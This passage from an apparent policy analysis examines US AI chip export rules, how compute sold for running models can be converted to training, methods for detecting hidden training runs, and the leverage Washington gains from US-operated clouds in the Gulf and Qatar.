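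Companies that wanted to build more could apply to become "validated end users". A top-tier company could get one approval that covered the whole middle tier, whereas a middle-tier company needed a new one for each country. Both kinds of company had to account for their chips twice a year, allow inspections and meet strict security standards. They might also have had to prove where a chip was by measuring how long it took to respond to signals from computers in known places.

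The rule also required an American company with the worldwide approval to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and three quarters in the top tier as a whole, with no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Of all the measures discussed here, this came closest to a direct requirement to keep the frontier at home. Model weights also needed a licence if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, which Heim estimated would cost at least $100 million in compute. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes an exemption for small amounts of compute. Weights that a developer had already published were also exempt.

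In practice, the rule would have led many foreigners to rent chips rather than own them. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, gave the example of Brunei, which would have had to buy cloud services from Amazon rather than build its own AI centre. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, doubted that a small Nepalese cloud company could get through the approval process, but wondered whether it should be building an AI data centre at all.

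The caps were looser than they sounded. Elon Musk had recently announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s, one of the world's largest, and a middle-tier country that used its whole allowance could have had half that many chips. That is a delay of eight months by the formula above. The doubled cap would at first have left no gap, although American clusters have grown since.

A bigger gap in the rule concerned chip rental. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, writes that the rule was meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres. It could limit how many chips went to a country like Malaysia, but Heim noted that it did not cover who rented them once they were there.

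The rule's effectiveness was never tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Anthropic had argued for keeping it because delay would give China time to smuggle in chips through third countries. The protests are at least evidence that the rule would have damaged goodwill among countries the United States would need as customers in a gradual takeoff.

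### The rule of November 2026

Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came 18 months later and took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies but the government may still amend it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

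The new rule covers the renting of compute that its predecessor did not restrict. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places also count. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across several that work as a single system. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already served them before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

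By Perkins Coie's conversion, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training compute at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. The 12 million TPP threshold is therefore far below what a frontier laboratory uses. A Chinese company could still rent many small blocks of chips from unconnected operators, but running one large training job across them would be difficult.

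A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in America are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exemption depends on monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under American export rules.

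BIS also formally scrapped the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps, the home shares and the legal category for model weights. This removes the control written specifically for weights, the one export that a seller can never take back. The new rule also does not require anyone to keep compute in the United States, so the frontier will stay there only if companies prefer to build there. An American company may build a cluster of any size in Malaysia, provided the exporter reports the shipments and the cluster does not serve too many Chinese customers.

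### Sorting by customer

The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from embargoed countries training advanced models. But whether a supplier needs a licence depends mostly on who the customer is, and hardly at all on what the customer computes. A supplier needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese bank that will use them to answer its customers' questions, but not to rent 50,000 in France to a French start-up that will train a frontier model. The only real exception based on the type of work is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper.

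This is practical because a supplier can look up a customer's parent company but cannot easily see what the customer is calculating, and chips that run models can often train them too. BIS has used headquarters as a test since November 2023, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

The rule's weak point is ownership, because a Chinese laboratory can rent through a company that looks Singaporean. The rule therefore requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. American officials already suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Goodrich said in 2025 that BIS had little capacity for enforcement, and that checking data centres was very difficult without a record of where all the chips were. The monthly reports should supply part of that record, but only for American companies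 in five countries.

### Selling to everyone except China

Some people think the United States should sell as much advanced computing as it can to countries other than China. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute argues that America supplies the world's advanced compute and should export it, "just not to China". *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, lists expected gains that include manufacturing jobs, economic growth, less Chinese influence, and American AI becoming the world's default.

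This approach and Egan's both exclude China, but they differ over a friendly government that wants a frontier cluster. Egan would generally try to keep that government below the frontier, while an exporter who worries only about China has no obvious reason to refuse. The case for refusing is that the chips would still be in the country if the government later changed or someone stole the weights.

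A country's friendship with the United States is also a poor guide to where chips sold there end up. Thailand is a treaty ally and Singapore is a close security partner, yet both are among the five countries that BIS considers unusually risky. Exporting widely to friends would therefore still require checks on the final user, which have been the least effective part of export control so far. If the checks did work, selling widely would have little downside in most scenarios, since the remaining danger would come from the friends themselves.

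### The design in a fast and a slow takeoff

A domestic lead in compute matters most if AI soon speeds up its own development. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute would probably be the decisive factor in competition with China.

The two-level design keeps the most important machines in the right place for this scenario, but the November rule suits it less well. At the twentyfold speed-up that Erdil described, about five years of ordinary progress would happen in the 90 days that existing data centres have to get a licence. An operator that ignores the deadline will "face future export restrictions", but losing next year's chips may not worry one that expects this year's chips to decide the competition. Model access works better because the developer can end it immediately without anyone's permission.

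Keeping frontier computing at home would not be enough on its own. The delays calculated earlier are based on algorithms improving at a steady rate. In a fast takeoff, algorithms would improve much faster, so a foreign cluster that obtained the new methods could catch up in weeks.

If AI progress is slow, officials risk restricting exports in anticipation of a breakthrough that does not come. Heim told ChinaTalk that the limits should rise if AI proved harmless over the following three years, and that there might be reason to control more if development accelerated. Fixed thresholds instead become stricter by default, because chips keep improving. After three more doublings in chip performance, 12 million TPP would equal about 95 chips instead of 760, and the rule would cover many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

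On the other hand, the November rule doesn't restrict most customers in friendly countries, so it has fewer drawbacks than the Diffusion Rule in a slow takeoff. But it offers less protection in a fast takeoff, because it doesn't limit how much frontier compute those countries may accumulate.

### When there is not enough power at home

All of this assumes that the United States can use the chips it keeps. In 2025 Dylan Patel said that Western countries already had too few data centres to absorb the chips that the Diffusion Rule would have diverted from elsewhere. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026) found American data centres waiting in queues to connect to the grid, and wanted federal regulators to offer faster connections to those that met higher security standards. In October 2026, DCD reported that, according to land records, the United States was considering 35 data centre-related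 developments on public land, while a state senator in Virginia proposed a three-year ban on new data centres.

Exports weaken the American lead if chips are scarce, because each chip sold abroad is one fewer for an American laboratory. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China addressed this case by giving American customers priority and limiting shipments of a chip to half the number sold for use in the United States. If electricity is scarce instead, a chip kept at home may sit in a warehouse, and selling it to a friendly country takes almost no computing power from American frontier laboratories.

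Rules that require companies to keep a set share of their computing at home work badly in a power shortage. Suppose an American company can get only two gigawatts at home. Under the Diffusion Rule's shares, it could have run at most four gigawatts worldwide, with no more than one outside the top tier of countries and 0.28 in any single middle-tier country. Each delay to a power line in Virginia would also have held back exports. A draft rule, described in a press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, would have approved the largest exports only to allies that made security promises and "matching" investments in American AI. Such investments could help if American developers were short of money, but they would do little to shorten waits for grid connections.

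Egan proposes extending "home" to Britain and Australia, which already share military technology with the United States under the AUKUS pact and would host frontier training as trusted partners. That would relieve the shortage if they could connect the clusters faster than the Americans can. It would also put some frontier computing under foreign law, and in an emergency the US government would need British or Australian consent to decide how those machines were used.

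## Why compute sold for running models can also build them

The two-level export design assumes that the United States can sell foreign buyers compute for running AI without also enabling them to build it. Whether it can depends on fungibility, or how easily compute obtained for one use can be put to another. Most chips on the market are highly fungible.

### What training needs that inference does not

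A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it runs a forward pass, in which numbers representing the text so far go through the model's layers to produce a prediction. Running a model, called inference, uses only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the prediction's error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training then updates the weights.

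These extra steps require more memory and more communication between chips. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chips also have to store intermediate results and several extra numbers for each weight. A large run spreads the work over thousands of chips, which have to pool their corrections before the next step can begin, often about once a second, so developers have traditionally put training clusters on one site with very fast links. For inference, a few servers can answer a customer without exchanging data with other servers.

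Systems for training AI models and systems for running them differ more in their wiring and memory than in their chips. An Nvidia H100 can do either job, depending on the software.

### Learning by answering questions

Developers used to do nearly all their training on text that already existed, so the model did not have to write anything. With reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems and learns from its own attempts. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, explain a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model:

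1. The model receives a question and writes several answers to it, anywhere from a few to hundreds.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it can check the result against the known one. For an essay, another model can grade the answer against a list of criteria.
3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group. If answer i scores rᵢ, its advantage is (rᵢ − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
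4. A backward pass and an update make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

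Developers therefore need questions that are hard for the model but within its reach, and finding them takes more inference. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions and answers in one stage of training a Qwen model, but Patel and AJ point out that selecting questions like these involves a lot of filtering and repeated runs of the model.

Inference can take most of the chip time in this kind of training, even though it accounts for fewer of the operations. Generating a token takes one forward pass, while learning from it takes another forward pass and a backward pass, or about three times as many operations. But during generation, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If, for illustration, generation runs at 5% of the chip's peak speed and learning at 30%, generation takes two thirds of the chip's time. Using other models to grade the output raises inference's share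 further.

A developer can also generate answers in one data centre and use them to update a model's weights in another. Patel and AJ know of at least one laboratory that uses inference clusters in quiet hours to produce synthetic data, which is training examples written by a model. A company has to build those clusters for peak demand, so the extra training material costs it almost nothing.

Many models now write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and up to a point, more reasoning gives better answers. A data centre that only runs models can therefore get better results from the same weights, and developers can use the best worked solutions to train the next model.

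Automated research matters most for a fast takeoff. When an AI agent writes code or plans an experiment, the chips it runs on are doing inference. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast. Agents like these would do much of the research in the feedback loop that supporters of a frontier-first strategy expect. A foreign government with a capable model and a large inference cluster could run thousands of them even under a ban on training, although the agents would need other compute for their experiments.

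### Where developers' compute goes

The number people usually quote for a model's training compute covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went to those runs. At OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of roughly $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong, it was 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai) and 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

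These are shares of spending, and shares of computation may differ because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The error ranges are also wide. Even so, a rule that counts only the operations in a final run, as the Diffusion Rule did for model weights, leaves out most of the compute used to develop a frontier model.

A competitor who already knows what works might reproduce a model for a fraction of its original cost. If so, we would expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their spending on final training runs than the leaders do. The evidence for this is thin. Z.ai doesn't fit the prediction, and MiniMax does, but its share drops to about 12% without its video models.

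Inference for customers also uses a large share of total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year roughly evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, R&D took the larger share.

An even split means that OpenAI could almost double its research compute if it stopped serving customers. No company would do that in normal times, but a government that believed a takeoff had begun might ask for it. People debating frontier-first and adoption-first strategies tend to overlook this. A country with a large domestic AI service industry has a reserve of compute for the frontier, so wide adoption at home sets back frontier development less in a fast takeoff than it seems to. Any foreign country that builds such an industry on American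 chips has the same kind of reserve.

### Converting 100,000 chips

Suppose a foreign operator owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. It stops serving customers for 90 days and trains a model, using 40% of the chips' peak speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The converted cluster would take 145 days to use that much compute. Developers rarely publish these figures now, but training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP. The converted cluster would therefore produce something like a frontier model of 2025, or a better one if its operator had learned newer methods.

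Many governments could afford the run. It takes 216 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, it would cost between $320 million and $650 million, mostly in lost rental income. Even the Diffusion Rule's basic cap of about 50,000 H100s per country would have allowed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

Foreign compute is still small in total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. America's partners could not match the United States even if they pooled all their chips. But training one dangerous model takes much less compute than that. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, and a tenth of it could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations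 in 90 days.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes 40% utilization, which is good even for a cluster built for training. Slow links between servers would leave chips idle, and at 15% utilization the same 90 days would yield only about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Slow links between chips limit training less than they used to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine them only occasionally, which can cut communication by a factor of 500. The INTELLECT-1 project trained a model this way over the ordinary internet, combining the copies once every 38 minutes. By mid-2025, such projects had produced only small models, with around 10 billion weights, which did worse than others of their size. It was still unclear whether the methods would work for frontier models. Scattered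 chips are better suited to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and an operator that starts from an open-weight model (one that anyone may download) needs only those stages.

Memory and chip design also limit how useful inference hardware is for training. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing capacity. Each unit of inference capacity therefore came with over 40% less raw computing capacity than a year earlier, and so with less potential for training. Some chips, such as Groq's, are made only for inference and would be close to useless for the backward pass used in training.

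If Washington exported only inference-only chips, buyers could still use them for much of reinforcement learning. The chips could run the models that write and grade answers, while a much smaller training cluster updated the weights. Nvidia's H20 is a partial test of this idea, because the company cut its calculating speed to meet American export limits for China but kept its memory fast. Patel and AJ found that it ran models better than the H100, and they expected the 2025 ban on it to hold back reinforcement learning in China. The limits on calculating speed had allowed the export of a chip that was very good at a large part of that training.

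Software and staff are harder to buy than chips. A reinforcement learning run needs thousands of simulated tasks that don't crash and that the model can't cheat on, and Patel and AJ think such a run takes a much larger engineering team than older kinds of training. A ministry that bought a cluster to run a tax chatbot would probably fail at this, but an established AI laboratory renting the same cluster might succeed.

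### Whether a seller would notice

Cloud companies already collect some of the evidence they would need to tell training from other work. They record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed ways of governing AI through hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari judged that software for identifying training was ready for use where customers cooperate, and earlier research had reached 95% accuracy. Meters built into the chip to count operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread.

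Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested what a seller could learn from sensors that Nvidia chips already have. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, none of which exposes the customer's data or the model's weights. They did 1,404 runs of 162 tasks on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. A standard machine-learning classifier given these readings told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, partly because training includes a backward pass, which uses energy that inference does not.

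Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs in a data centre were training, it would flag 99 of them and about 300 other jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it cuts off a hospital's access to compute.

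Another weakness of the sensors is that software on the machine reports their readings. A company that rents out its own chips can protect that software from its customers. But if a foreign company owns the chips, it also controls the software, so the seller can rely on the readings only if the hardware protects them from tampering.

An external instrument avoids the problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models their classifier had not seen. Weight updates stood out most because memory speed limits them and power use dips during them. The method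 requires physical access, and nobody has shown that it works on other chips.

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of probes, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter could monitor a whole building. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the method's alarm.

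The most recent study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), instead checks whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson recorded an H200's supply current while the chip was idle and while it ran a model, then flagged anything that looked different. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, though it had seen no examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which would be about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. An operator could probably ignore most of these, because a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. The method depends on an accurate original recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the alarm may sound almost constantly, and if someone has corrupted it, the detector can miss training without any sign of trouble.

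Disguised training is harder to detect, and in the hardest cases Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

None of these detectors is a complete answer, because they look for the backward pass or the weight update. A data centre that generates answers for a training run in another country is doing inference, as is one that runs AI systems that do AI research, so a detector would correctly report no training in either case. Detectors also can't show why a customer is training a model, and many customers have ordinary reasons to adapt a small model to their own documents. The seller still has to know who the customer is and how much compute it uses in total.

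### Why the operator matters more than the chip

Dean Ball was the main staff author of the 2025 executive order on promoting exports of American AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, Ball raises a concern about fungibility that is unrelated to training. American companies could build data centres abroad, perhaps with subsidised loans from American taxpayers, and customers could use them to run Chinese models, an outcome Ball calls "a strategic loss". The order therefore calls for packages that include American models and applications as well as chips.

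AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) gives a technical reason for the concern, which is that AI chips run anyone's models. Many of the companies and governments that want to run a model on their own machines choose open ones, and the best of these are mostly Chinese. Officials often cite Huawei's success with 5G as the example to copy, but countries that buy Huawei's 5G equipment also have to use its software.

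Sensors would not help much with this. According to Rahman and Tajdari, one existing system can tell families of models apart with 87 to 93% accuracy, but it makes the work take at least 13 times as long. A company that operates the data centre doesn't need such a system if it chooses which models to install.

Selling access to a model is therefore the best hedge, because the customer never controls what the chips do. The customer could still distil the model, but would need compute from somewhere else to do it. Renting out chips in data centres that American companies operate also works reasonably well if the companies monitor what runs there and have the authority to stop it. But the November 2026 rule mostly requires them to check who the customer is. IFP recommends American-operated cloud services as the main form of export to countries outside America's closest allies.

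This strategy fails when chips are sold to a foreign operator on the understanding that they are for inference. In a slow takeoff, the damage may be modest, perhaps a rival model that is a year or two out of date. In a fast one, the buyer could switch the chips to training or use them to run AI researchers, and the seller could neither be sure this was happening nor do much about it. Tamper-proof meters or resident inspectors with power probes might eventually make such sales workable, but the meters are years away, and a host government can expel the inspectors.

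Ball doubts that foreign governments will rely on data centres abroad for work they consider critical, and notes that the United States would not do so either. An American-operated data centre in the partner country is the obvious compromise, but the partner could seize it.

Officials measuring a partner's distance from the frontier should therefore count any inference chips it could convert to training. If a partner operates 10,000 chips for training and 90,000 for inference, it has a seventh as many as the largest American site, which has 700,000. By the earlier rule of thumb (eight months for each halving), it is about 22 months behind. If an American company operates the inference chips and can keep them from being converted, only the 10,000 count, and the gap is about 49 months.

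## Making partners depend on US-controlled clouds

An American company that runs a foreign government's AI services can stop running them, which gives Washington leverage. Washington has this leverage even over customers who already have the service and have built their own systems on it, whereas chip exports give it leverage mainly over buyers who are still waiting for chips.

### Why a threat gains force over time

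Suppose a health ministry moves its patient records to an American cloud and uses American models to schedule operations. In the first month, it can go back to its old system. Five years later, it has scrapped the old system, few staff remember it, and hundreds of smaller programs rely on the new one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing the service would now take 12 months, each month without it would cost the country $500 million, and the move itself would cost $2 billion. A sudden cut-off would then cost $8 billion. If the government is sure that Washington will carry out its threat and that giving in will end the matter, it should accept any demand that costs less than $8 billion, and otherwise refuse and switch. If it thinks the chance of a cut-off is only 25%, it should concede at most $2 billion.

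Advance notice of a cut-off also weakens the threat. With a year's warning, the ministry could build the replacement first and pay only the $2 billion for the move. So the threat is strongest when the cut-off would be sudden, but a sudden cut-off would frighten the supplier's other customers most. Foreign governments have some reason to believe such threats because Washington shut off access to Anthropic's latest models for 18 days in June 2026, as Lawfare describes.

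*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of this kind of power. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and agencies able to use that authority. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funds after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

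American clouds allow both effects, but the comparison with SWIFT overstates their power. SWIFT links each bank to thousands of others, and a rival system could not replace those links unless the other banks moved too. A ministry can leave Microsoft's cloud without waiting for other customers to move, and it loses only what Microsoft provided. American leverage over AI customers therefore comes mostly from scarcity and the cost of moving, and both can fall.

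### Who controls a data centre

A "US-controlled" data centre may be under American control in some respects and foreign control in others. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Kind of control | What Washington could do with it | How soon the partner would feel it | How the host could resist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Press an American owner to close or sell the site | Months | Seize the buildings and machines |
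| Operation | Have the operator lock out users and delete models | Minutes to hours | Take over the machines before the operator acts |
| Chip supply | Refuse new chips and spare parts | One to several years | Stockpile, or buy elsewhere |
| Software updates | Withhold new models and security fixes | Weeks to months | Keep running the old versions |
| Law | Order companies to stop, and punish those that refuse | Days to months | Order companies on its soil to carry on |

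Operation is the fastest of these, but an operator needs a working connection and, for some tasks, staff on site. American law has the widest reach. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to whoever now has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale, and covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment. But a foreign owner that breaks the rule still has the chips, and Washington can only punish it afterwards.

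### The Gulf deals

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. G42, the Emirati company that had long waited for licences, is building the one-gigawatt site, called Stargate UAE. The partners' announcement that month named OpenAI and Oracle as operators, so American companies would run the computing, while the Emiratis would have the land and buildings.

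Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, wanted its own chips. It announced plans for 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Both Humain and G42 hoped to get enough high-end chips to train frontier models themselves.

Washington tightly restricted the supply of chips for more than a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. It reportedly acted only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting conditions. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only a first batch.

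That month the United States gave up much of this leverage. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category that includes many of America's closest allies. To justify the change, BIS cited the UAE's support against Iran, its investment in the United States and its own export controls.

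The new status does not let everyone in the UAE buy AI chips freely. Only listed buyers can receive them without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

To stay on the list without reapplying, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. The rule does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would strengthen American legal authority, though the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi. If G42 also moved its headquarters, it might qualify for the exemption that lets American companies ship chips to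 Malaysia and the other four countries BIS considers risky.

The deadline preserves some leverage, because BIS can let the approval lapse. But a lapse would affect only later orders, and the rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 may buy before then. G42 can therefore weaken that leverage by stockpiling chips by April.

Just Security objected that the July rule removed the conditions in earlier licences, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and that the UAE had made no new security commitments or visible concessions on China in return. The November rule has since restricted much of that remote use. BIS put it in the part of its regulations that a place on the UAE list does not override, so a listed company still needs a licence to supply Chinese customers with significant compute. But the rule did not restore the other security conditions or cap the size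 of Emirati clusters.

Construction has been slower than the diplomacy. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that a G42 company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned cluster, and is preparing to bring them into service.

### A different split in Qatar

Washington negotiated a clearer division of control with Qatar. Under a deal announced on 23 November 2026, the United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

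The department did not say which chips it meant. If they are Blackwells, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, QAI's share would equal about 250,000 H100s, a little over a third of the capacity of the largest American site known to Epoch AI. By the eight-month rule of thumb, QAI would be about a year behind. All 300,000 chips would equal about 750,000 H100s, slightly more than the American site has. This comparison overstates Qatar's position, since its chips will arrive over two years and probably go to several sites, while American clusters keep growing. Still, how far behind Qatar would be depends heavily on whether American operators keep control of the machines they run there.

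### What the host can threaten in return

Once an American company has put tens of billions of dollars of equipment in another country, the company and the host government depend on each other. The host can cut the power, refuse visas to engineers or send soldiers to seize the site. After a seizure, the operator could delete its models remotely, and the host would stop getting new chips and software updates. But the chips already there would keep working for years, and the host could run other models on them.

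Lesser threats may be more useful because they are more believable. American developers face long waits for grid connections at home, so a government that can offer several gigawatts can ask for better terms. Just Security cites a model's estimate that, before the Iran war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States.

The war has made the Gulf a less attractive place to build data centres. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in July. In the same model, a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year would push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. That weakens the UAE's bargaining position. Iran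 could also interrupt a service that both the US and UAE governments wanted to keep running.

Capital gives the Gulf states influence that does not depend on where the chips are. Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors, and that regional funds are reportedly discussing a share of a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. A lab that needs this money has a reason to lobby against cutting off the investors' home country.

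Money can also reach people close to government. The UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The November 2025 chip approvals came later, though that doesn't prove a connection.

Some hosts want to become suppliers. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible Emirati export. If customers in Africa or South Asia came to rely on Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have its own hub. Washington could still reach those customers where American companies ran the service, but it would need Emirati cooperation where G42 ran it.

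The United States can also make a larger threat, which is to withdraw the military protection that the Gulf monarchies rely on. That threat may be the main deterrent to a seizure, and it would work whoever ran the data centres. Some observers suspected that the Gulf states invested in American AI partly to give Washington another reason to protect them. If so, they wanted to depend on the United States.

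### The American SI Exports Program

The Gulf deals came from negotiations with individual governments. The United States is also trying to spread dependence on its technology through a standing programme, which President Trump established in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. It began as the American AI Exports Program, but official documents now use "SI" instead of "AI", short for "super intelligence".

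The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or finance. An American company must lead each group. The hardware must normally have at least 51% American content by value, and American owners must hold at least 51% of the company behind the model. Open-weight models, except Chinese ones, can qualify if an American-owned company installs and supports them. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models for its own country.

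These requirements ensure the packages are mostly American, but they don't give American companies control over what happens after a sale. Applicants have to describe who will build, own and operate the system, but the call doesn't require the operator to be American. Buyers may also choose only some of the layers. A government that bought the servers but not the models would depend on the United States for little more than spare parts, updates and future chips.

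Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the consortia's packages. The consortia also get introductions to foreign officials, priority in export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but the government does not promise them a licence or a loan.

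A package can create dependence without much hardware. Salesforce, one of the 33, offers AI agents that work inside its business software, and says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. An agency that has fitted its records and procedures to that software may find it harder to replace than chips.

Applications for a second, "on-demand" phase opened on 30 November. In this phase, companies can seek help with a single deal without offering every layer. That suits a government with a specific need, but a deal for one layer may be easier to leave.

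### Would the deals have happened anyway?

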